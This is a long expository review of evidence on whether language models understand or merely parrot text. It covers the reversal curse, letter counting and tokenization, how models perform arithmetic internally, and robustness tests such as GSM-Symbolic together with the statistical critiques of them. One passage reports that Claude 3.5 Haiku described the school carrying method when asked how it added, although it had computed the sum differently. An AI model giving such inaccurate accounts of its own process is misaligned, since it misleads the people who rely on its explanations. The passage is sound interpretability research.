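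Then they repeated the training but never hid the first item in a fact, so the model never had to predict A from B. Accuracy on reversed questions dropped to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. One of these datasets contained 20,000 facts made up of abstract symbols. The models saw 19,800 of them in both directions but still couldn't reverse the other 200 unless their training had included the reverse prediction for those facts too.

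They also recorded the internal activity of the models that had learned to answer in both directions, at the point where the model fills in the answer, and compared each fact with its own reverse and with other facts. If the model had a single representation of the fact, the two directions should have been unusually close together, but they were far apart. The researchers then tested whether a simple classifier could recognize a consistent internal step from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't distinguish this step from the step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject.

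Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries. A simple classifier could miss a more complicated link. The models were also small (340 million weights for BERT and 4 billion for Gemma), so the largest models may organize facts differently. Still, correct answers in both directions don't show that a model has formed a single concept of the relation. But storing two entries doesn't rule out understanding. Someone learning French may practice "maison" to "house" and "house" to "maison" separately and still know what a house is.

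### How the wording affects recall

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, suspected that the model stored the fact but had difficulty retrieving it when asked in the reverse direction. They trained six chat models on the invented celebrities and asked each question first as an open question and then with four options. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The scores for open questions measure how many words of the correct answer appeared in the response. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

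| Order in training | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Give the description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Give the name | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Give the description | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Give the name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

A model that had learned facts with the name first could almost never produce the name from the description, but it could usually pick the name from four options. This is probably because the model can take each option, such as "Daphne Barrington", recall her film in the order it learned them, and check whether it matches the description.

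More oddly, a model trained with the description first could name the person when asked directly, but did little better than guessing when it had to pick the right name from a list. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the facts usually began with a name, even if the question began with a description. Starting from a name doesn't help a model that was not trained to go from the name to the description. One model had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was Uriah Hawthorne, but when given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work, and chose him.

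Lin and colleagues call this habit a thinking bias. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 didn't remove it, and practice questions about other invented people improved the answers only for those people. So whether a model can use a fact depends on whether the training text started from the same item the model starts from when it answers. The model could choose the right name from a list, which shows that it had learned more than a string to recite. But its success in one format and failure in another fits Marcus's complaint that the answers depend on the details of the question.

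### Learning from the prompt and from training

Berglund and colleagues tested reversal in context with one fact at a time. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the entire dataset of invented celebrities and, separately, putting that same dataset in its prompt. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the right name and three wrong ones.

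The model answered almost all reversed questions correctly when the dataset was in the prompt, but got almost all of them wrong after fine-tuning. It did worse than guessing because it tended to answer with names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description.

Lampinen and colleagues found a narrower gap between prompting and fine-tuning on other material. Using nonsense words, they taught the model comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Prompting still worked better. They also built a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with invented words, and here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. They suggest that related facts helped. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may link eagles back to birds because it has also learned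 that eagles have wings. The invented celebrities had no such connections, so the near-zero scores on them probably overstate how badly models reverse ordinary knowledge.

The researchers also found a remedy that needs no new training method. They had a model read the training sentences in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the reversed celebrity questions as the model with everything in its prompt. A language model can therefore supply the missing direction for its own training. A system that had learned no general rule for reversing facts could hardly write such reversals for invented people, so the curse is better evidence about how training stores facts than about whether models can reason with them.

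### Recall in people

People also recall things more easily in the order they learned them. Most can say the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Golovneva and colleagues give an example from GPT-4 in March 2024. It could supply the line of the US national anthem that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". But when they gave it that next line and asked what comes before, it answered with the line about the rockets and bombs, which is one line too early. Many Americans would find this question hard too, and might have to sing the verse from the beginning to answer it.

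The likeness is less clear for facts. One *Reversal Curse* author guessed on LessWrong that people also learn in one direction but make up for it by going over what they have learned. Someone learning Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house" and so practice both orders. A commenter suggested testing this by asking one group to name Tom Cruise's mother and another to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The commenter expected people to do worse on the second question because they file the information under the celebrity.

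Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which people found backward recall harder than forward recall, and some evidence that the two rely on different processes. But some of those studies tested people on digits or short lists they had just heard, which is more like a model using its prompt, where reversal usually works, than like recalling something from training. People also only recall less in the backward direction, whereas the fine-tuned models showed no sign of having learned the reverse link. Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect that stark.

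Marcus dismissed the comparison. He wouldn't accept a calculator that was slower and less accurate with awkward numbers just because people are, and he thought computers should make the best use of their information whatever the limits of human memory. That is a reasonable demand to make of a product. But the stochastic parrots claim is about whether a system understands anything, and the comparison matters there because people also recall facts better in one direction, even though they understand what a mother is.

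### The reversal curse in 2026

Queen and Zou retested the effect on models released up to September 2026 and found that it is smaller in current models but has not gone away. Common facts were never much affected, because large training sets usually contain them in both orders. Rare facts remain a problem however much text a developer collects, because many of them appear only once or twice. The Tom Cruise question is no longer much use as a test, because many articles about the reversal curse have named Pfeiffer's son and a model may well have learned the answer in that direction.

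Web search avoids the problem for published facts. A search engine can find a page from either name, and the model can usually reverse a fact once the page is in its context, as even the smallest GPT-3 could. Marcus noted in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing, which combined a language model with search, did somewhat better on questions about real people. He expected it to have trouble with questions about the invented people, since it would have nothing to look up. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own unpublished records may have the same problem unless it also lets the model search them.

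Written-out reasoning can help a model answer a reversed question without any outside source. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model can list famous actors, recall each one's mother and stop when the names match, so that every step runs in the direction it learned. One LessWrong commenter got GPT-3.5 to pick out Cruise in roughly this way, but had given it a list of actors similar to him. The method works only if the model can think of the right candidate and can recall the fact from that candidate's name. It would be much less useful for finding the composer of an obscure symphony, because the model might have to go through thousands of names and would still miss a composer it had seen mentioned only once, after the title of the work.

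## Mistakes in counting letters and in arithmetic

A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may never have processed a sentence that gave the fact in that order. But counting the r's in "strawberry" or adding two numbers doesn't depend on a rare fact. The question contains everything a person needs to answer it, and a short procedure gives the right answer every time. When a model gets such a question wrong, critics suspect it isn't following any procedure.

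### How "strawberry" reaches a model

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, this method learns chunks of text from how often they occur. The program starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbors in a large sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It then searches again with the new token included, so once "e" and "r" have become "er", "er" can merge with a neighboring letter. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single tokens and rarer words consist of several.

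Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that the tokenizer of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models of 2024, splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives a code number for each piece and looks up the long list of values it learned for that number in training. Like a product number in a catalogue, the code number for "berry" does not show that the piece has five letters or that two of them are the same.

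To answer correctly, the model must have learned how many r's each token contains, and it must add them up:

r's in "strawberry" = r's in "st" + r's in "raw" + r's in "berry" = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the count of a letter in a word always equals the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the number of each letter in every token. Tokenization therefore hides the letters without making an exact count impossible.

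The stored counts have to come from text that shows how words are spelled, such as dictionaries, spelling lessons, typing errors and words with a hyphen between every letter. Models learn a lot about spelling from such text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made almost no mistakes in McCoy and colleagues' spelling test, so ignorance of spelling can't fully explain why models miscount letters.

The usual wrong answer, two, could come from a model registering only whether each token contains an r, since two of the three tokens do. If this were the general cause, models should have particular trouble with double letters inside one token.

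### Testing the possible causes

Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 randomly chosen words and asked how many times each letter occurs in each word. The prompt included a worked example with the correct counts for "strawberry", and the models had to answer immediately. A word was marked wrong if any of its letter counts was wrong. GPT-4o got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the other models got more than half wrong.

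The researchers then calculated how closely the errors followed various features of the words. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean a perfect one.

| Feature of the word | GPT-4o | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
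| Number of repeated letters | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Rare words were no harder than common ones, which is evidence against the view that the models recite counts seen in training. Most errors involved repeated letters. For letters that occur exactly twice, the models did about equally badly whether both copies were in one token or in two, so the idea that models miscount the r's in "strawberry" because two of them share a token doesn't hold as a general explanation. The models seldom reported a letter that wasn't in the word. They mostly identified the right letters but gave the wrong counts, and when a letter occurred two or three times, the count was usually too low.

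Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is counting and that tokenization plays no fundamental part. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because the models received tokens instead of letters in both conditions, and a better test would remove tokenization.

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested how well models count the occurrences of a letter in a word, using 500 random words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and eight open models were right between 27.2% and 60.8% of the time. Xu and Ma then made the open models' tokenizers split the words into single letters, and also tried putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. The models did no better overall, and some did worse, so Xu and Ma rejected tokenization as the cause. They also rejected a theory that words with many different letters are harder. Accuracy instead fell as words got longer,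 starting at about ten letters.

A later paper, *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), offers a reason why separate letters didn't help. It reports that a model given a word as single letters reassembles the whole word internally and then works with that, so it doesn't necessarily keep using the letters separately.

This also weakens another of Xu and Ma's arguments. They found that models could still judge whether a film review was positive when it was split into separate letters, and they took this as proof that the models can reason about characters. A model that rebuilds the words could judge the review without that reasoning.

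Separating the letters does help when the model can also write out its count. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) treats the two together as the conditions for counting properly. That fits both sets of results, since splitting the word gives the model separate items to count, and writing lets it keep a running total. Even then, models counted z, the rarest letter in English, more accurately than e, the most common. If accuracy depended only on practice, one would expect the reverse.

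### The right count inside a wrong answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, examined the internal workings of small open models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion weights. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is" and took the model's most likely next token as its answer. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models almost always answered 1, while the LLaMA models spread their answers nearly evenly over the three numbers.

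The models' internal activity nevertheless contained information about the right count. Datta and colleagues trained probes on it, like those that recovered the Othello board, and the probes could detect how often the letter occurred, even in words they had not been trained on. The researchers also copied activity from one prompt into another to see which parts of the network affected the answer, and found that a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct count. Larger models and models with post-training showed the same pattern.

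A letter that occurs in a word usually occurs once, so 1 is a likely guess for a system that predicts text. As in McCoy and colleagues' cipher tests, the general likelihood of an answer seems to have outweighed its fit to the question. Explanations that blame only the tokenizer omit this effect. Critics can fairly say that habits learned from predicting text contribute to the mistake, but not that the model had only those habits, because some part of it had registered the letters.

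### Success on unfamiliar words

A model may get the strawberry question right only because that question was in its training data, so testers need less well-known words. Xu and Ma used a random sample of words, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them approached 100% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. So even in 2024, a leading model could count the letters in ordinary words if it spelled them out first. Training directly on the task was a much narrower remedy. After Llama 3 was trained to count a given letter, its accuracy at that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting *all* the letters in a word fell from 74.6% to 64.4%.

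Newer evidence comes from practical tasks that require attention to individual characters. In one task from *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), models had to turn a text into a log of keystrokes, one character at a time, and rebuild a text from such a log. The table compares two older models with reasoning models from the same companies. The last column gives the average number of tokens each model produced per question.

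| Model | Text to keystrokes | Keystrokes to text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 0% | 22 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 99% | 100% | 1,011 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 0% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 94% | 2,102 |

The reasoning models succeed by spelling the text out in their written steps, where each letter can be a separate token. This takes far more computing than answering directly. When Hou and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini reason less, its accuracy at restoring text with disguised letters dropped from 47% to 20%. Small models mostly failed, with or without reasoning training. GPT-5's Morse and Caesar cipher texts were on average 96% similar to the correct ones, but only 40% had no errors.

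The best models therefore succeed on much more than the famous word, and Queen and Zou list letter counting among the failures that have largely disappeared from current models. But the models depend on written steps to succeed. In Datta and colleagues' paper, also from 2026, small models could do no better than guess when they had to answer in a single token.

### "Three plus five equals"

Arithmetic entered the debate earlier, in an appendix to *Climbing towards NLU*. Bender and Koller five times gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". Four of its continuations gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other was dialogue that didn't answer the sum. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that has learned only from the form of language. In their view, solving a sum requires a reader to connect the words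 with something outside them, in this case numbers.

The prediction failed before the paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. On May 28, OpenAI's *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020) announced GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text but could add. Its accuracy at addition, listed in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), depended on how long the numbers were and whether the prompt included solved examples.

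| Digits in each number | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% |

"Three plus five equals" was an odd choice of test because the phrase and its answer appear together in many schoolbooks, so a model that perfectly parroted its training text should complete it easily. GPT-2's failure showed that it was a weak predictor, and a later model's success on such a short sum could be memorization. The prediction was wrong, but that is little evidence about whether a model that gets the sum right understands numbers.

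Longer sums are more informative because there are more of them to memorize. A large model could memorize the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their three-digit test sums and found very few. They also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. This evidence is ambiguous, because a model that had memorized the sums of single digits and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

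### Why longer numbers are harder

The steep fall in GPT-3's scores is the strongest evidence for the critics. A person who understands column addition is slower with five digits than with two and makes a few more mistakes, but doesn't go from getting every sum right to getting nearly every sum wrong. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports an even sharper limit in a small case study, where GPT-3 added and subtracted perfectly up to 1,000 but got only particular sums right above that.

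Some of the correct answers in arithmetic look like recitation. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that GPT-3 did well on small numbers and on long ones that probably appear often in text, such as 12345678 + 87654321. It also cites a study by Razeghi and colleagues, in which the models' arithmetic accuracy closely followed how often the numbers occur in large collections of text.

But two features of the test would make addition harder even for a system that understood it. Tokenizers cut long numbers into chunks that often don't line up. A tokenizer that takes three digits at a time from the left splits 1234 into "123" and "4", and 56789 into "567" and "89". The 4 and the 9 belong in the same column, but the 4 is a whole token and the 9 is half of one.

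The model also has to write the answer from left to right, whereas children learn to add from the right. The last digit of a number being added can change the first digit of the answer: 499,999 + 500,000 is 999,999, but 499,999 + 500,001 is 1,000,000. The model must therefore, in effect, finish the whole sum before producing its first token. A person who had to say the first digit immediately would also make mistakes.

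*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) found that models trained to add failed on numbers longer or shorter than those in training. It reported that larger models, more computing and more data all seemed unable to solve this problem.

Writing down the steps partly remedied these mistakes. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) gave GPT-3 four worked examples and then tested it on sums of up to 30 digits. Its accuracy rose when the examples included intermediate steps and rose further when the steps were smaller, even on numbers longer than those in the examples.

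Multiplication errors persisted longer. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The school method takes 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers. If GPT-4 had followed this method and made random errors, a score of 59% would imply that it got each product right about 94% of the time, and it should then have scored about 39% on the four-digit problems. (This rough calculation ignores the additions at the end, which would lower the figure only slightly.) Its actual score of 4% suggests that it wasn't following the method at all.

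Dziri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it had been trained on and failed on larger ones. They argued that the models match parts of a problem to calculations in their training data instead of learning the method. The wrong answers often had the correct first and last digits. Those are the easiest to get without the full procedure, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits.

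A later experiment showed that this depended more on the training than on the kind of network. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber used a small version of GPT-2, the family of models that had failed to add three and five. They first trained it to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. With ordinary training, the same network couldn't get beyond four digits.

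### Addition in base 9

If a model gets a sum right, it may have worked out the answer or recalled it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by changing the number base. Everyday numbers are in base 10, where a column carries when it reaches ten. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine.

In base 10, 36 + 58 is 94. In base 9, 6 and 8 make fourteen, which is one nine and five left over, so the adder writes 5 and carries 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make nine, which is one nine and nothing left over, so the answer is 105. The question looks the same, but the memorized answer is now wrong. The method still works once ten is replaced with nine, but someone who has learned only the answers has to learn new ones.

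A model might also fail because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked for the whole number that follows a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 hasn't understood the rule. They tested two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Bases 8 and 16 are familiar from computing and the other two are rare, so the researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

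Arithmetic was one of 11 tasks they altered in this way. In another, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but substantially worse than on the normal versions. GPT-4's scores fell even when it reasoned step by step. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

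People would also do worse in base 9, particularly in a hurry, because most adults have added in base 10 for decades and would have to stop themselves from carrying at ten. But after a few minutes' practice, a careful adult with a pencil would get nearly all two-digit sums right. GPT-4 could also write out its working and still fell short, which was good evidence that its skill at addition was narrower than a person's. That evidence dates from 2023, however, and the retest that covered letter counting found that this failure has largely gone too.

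### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability research can show how a model computes a sum when it answers immediately. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths.

One path deals with approximate size. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate another for a sum of about 92. The second path deals only with the last digits. A feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates one for a sum ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

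The model uses its estimate of the sum's size, rather than carrying a 1, to determine whether the tens digit is 8 or 9. If the estimate were far enough off, the answer would be wrong by exactly ten.

The second path resembles a small table of sums. The model uses this table quite generally, though a critic might regard it as memorized. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature for 6 and 9 active when the model had to supply the year of a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, even though the reference contains no explicit sum. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995.

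When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had actually computed the sum differently, and its explanation matched what people write about addition. The stochastic parrots view therefore describes the model's explanation fairly well, but it describes poorly how the model added the numbers.

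Other researchers have found that models represent digits in a circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used 800 three-digit sums and tried to detect the first digit of a model's answer from its internal activity. Probes that looked for the digits around a circle succeeded, but those that looked along a straight line failed. A circle suits arithmetic because the digits start again after 9. On a clock face numbered 0 to 9, moving 9 places on from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes addition as this kind of rotation.

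In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how individual neurons, the smallest computing units of a network, contribute to arithmetic in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They found many neurons that each follow a rule of thumb. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to an even number or to a particular last digit. No single rule is precise, but the correct answer satisfies more of them than any other number does. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both an algorithm and memorization.

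The two accounts are similar, because "about 92" and "ends in 5" are also rules of thumb. They differ mainly in how much order the researchers find in the way the rules combine. Both also help explain why models make mistakes with long numbers. Approximate size and last digit are enough to determine a two-digit answer, but not the middle digits of a longer one, which GPT-4 tended to get wrong in long multiplications. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) concludes from experiments with numbers of different lengths that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, has no general rule for addition.

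### Calculation or imitation

A critic can call this an imitation of arithmetic. Someone who understands addition knows that the method works for numbers of any length and why it works, whereas these rules work only for the range covered in training. The model can recite the reason for carrying but doesn't use it. Bender and Koller originally objected that the words never connect with numbers. On that view, a feature for "about 92" connects only with other features that training on text produced.

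Others would say that the model calculates by an unusual method. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, without carrying digits, and people don't call this an imitation of multiplication. Shopkeepers who estimate a total and check the last digit are also doing arithmetic. On this view, a process calculates if its internal states represent quantities and it combines them so that the result depends on those quantities in the right way. The model's two paths for adding 36 and 59 meet that standard.

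One way to test the second view is to give a model sums it can't have memorized. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) trained a small network from scratch on three quarters of all 16,384 sums of two seven-digit binary numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network learned to add the pairs it hadn't seen. This shows that training on text-like sequences can produce a network that works out answers.

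The case for calculation is better, at least for numbers of the lengths a model handles reliably. A parrot, as defined in 2021, combines forms according to how they combine in its training data, but GPT-3 got 80.4% of three-digit sums right although hardly any of them were in its training data. The network learned facts about size and last digits, which are properties of numbers rather than words. Still, calculating this way falls far short of understanding addition. The critics are right that a model could have all these rules without anything that corresponds to the reason they work, and Wu and colleagues' results in other bases suggest that the models of 2023 were in roughly that position.

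### With and without written steps

Reasoning training changes what the network has to do in one step. If a model writes out a long addition column by column, each step is a sum of two digits and a carry, which even old models could do. The network's rules of thumb then only have to handle small numbers, and the general method is in the text it writes. A model that correctly applies this method to new numbers is doing more than repeating it, even if it imitates the written method from schoolbooks, as children do at first.

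Using a calculator or a short program removes most of the remaining risk of error. Xu and Ma found that models specialized in programming still miscounted letters when they answered in words, but solved the same tasks perfectly when asked to write Python code. With such a tool, the model still has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers correctly, but the program does the arithmetic, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model itself can add.

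In 2026, a leading model that writes out its steps should get ordinary sums and letter counts right, even in unfamiliar bases and words. Such systems have proved open mathematical conjectures, so it would be strange if they couldn't. There is less evidence about how the same models do when they answer at once, partly because they now write out steps by default. Without written steps, they must still fail once the numbers are long enough. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before it produces the first digit, while the work a multiplication requires grows with the length of the numbers. Training like Deng and colleagues' can raise the length at which models fail, and a few lines of scratch work raise it much further.

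## Answers that change when a question is reworded

A model that adds 36 and 59 correctly may get a word problem wrong when someone changes the story around the numbers. Critics often cite such failures as a sign that the model is matching familiar text. But these critics group together several kinds of change that test different things, and some also make the problem harder.

### Four ways to change a question

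GSM8K, a popular collection of nearly 8,800 school math problems, includes one about a child's toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. Subtracting the other toys from the total gives the number of balls: 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The table gives four ways to change the problem, with invented examples.

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
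|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | The total comes first and the other toys afterward | 14 |
| New names or numbers | 40 blocks, 25 animals, 30 rings, 205 toys in all | 110 |
| Irrelevant detail | Three of the blocks have scratches | 14 |
| Greater difficulty | The child loses half the balls; how many are left? | 7 |

Rewording a question tests the stochastic parrots claim most directly, because it changes the form but keeps the meaning. A model that copies familiar text should do best on the wording closest to that text. "Embers of Autoregression" reports a similar effect in GPT-4, which decoded ciphers more accurately when the hidden sentence was a likely one. Because language models often pick tokens partly at random, a tester has to show that answers differ more between two wordings than between two attempts at the same wording.

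Changing the numbers in the question reveals whether a model has memorized the answer 14, but not whether it has memorized the steps, because subtracting everything else from the total still works. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, while new names don't.

Adding an irrelevant detail to a school problem exposes a model that has learned to use every number it is given. The detail may also mislead a reader who understands the problem but assumes the writer included it for a reason.

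Lower accuracy on harder versions of a question is the weakest evidence of copying, because people also do worse on harder problems. The errors become informative if accuracy falls by more than the extra steps can explain, or if a model fails on a short unfamiliar problem after solving a long familiar one.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They suspected that GSM8K scores were too high because its questions had ended up in training data. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. In a problem about toys, for instance, the number of blocks could be anything from 5 to 100. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Each prompt gave eight solved problems before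 the question, and the models wrote out their steps.

They also made some of the problems harder. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The hardest version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the hour costs $18. In a separate set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

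| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses harder | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat version) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

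Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered most models' scores by a few points, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied among the 50 sets of questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

Adding the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In the kiwi problem, which comes from this set, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, since size doesn't affect the count. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, although a few weaker ones improved a great deal.

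Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. But o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored about the same at every level of difficulty, which doesn't fit this conclusion well.

### Were the drops real?

If a model gets 87 of 100 questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, so Gemma 2 9B's drop from 87.0% to 79.1% could be partly luck. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). When they tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. When they analyzed the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

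They also noticed that the new numbers tended to be larger. The template for the toy problem requires at least 100 toys and at least 85 bouncy balls, so it can't generate the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. They estimated from separate addition tests that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, but 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, however, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and both estimates come from a single template.

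Some variation among the 50 sets is expected by chance. If a model has a probability *p* of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the variance of its score is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Ivanova and colleagues point out that scores should therefore vary more as problems get harder and accuracy falls from 90% toward 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken the growing variation as a sign that pattern matching was becoming harder.

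Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others, they found a significant change in 8 of the 20. They confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger overall, and accounting for the size of the numbers removed the significant effect in four cases.

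Długosz and colleagues then looked for causes by changing the form of the solved examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so its weakness was probably calculation. A small Gemma model improved when the examples listed the known quantities before the solution, which suggests that it had been mixing up which number belonged to what. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they could find was patterns learned in training. So the copying hypothesis may be right about two of these 20 models, all of which are small and old by 2026 standards.

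Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem solves it every time, whatever the names are, rather than with a probability of 87%. Gemma 2 9B, however, got some problems right with the original names and wrong with different ones. The researchers had set the model to always choose the most likely token, so random choice of tokens can't explain the difference.

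This reply is a stronger argument than the one from averages. Changing the names in a problem doesn't change the arithmetic, so if the answer changes, the cause must be something that shouldn't matter. But the reply supports a narrower conclusion, that the names affected some of Gemma's answers. Gemma's average accuracy with new names stayed close to the original.

### Whether the irrelevant clauses were irrelevant

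None of this explains the drop on GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found the drop significant for all 25 models and called it the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning.

The best challenge to Apple's result is that some of the added clauses may not have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 LessWrong post, repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original set, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses in the same style. All three models again did much worse. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117. On those, accuracy dropped by no more than two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

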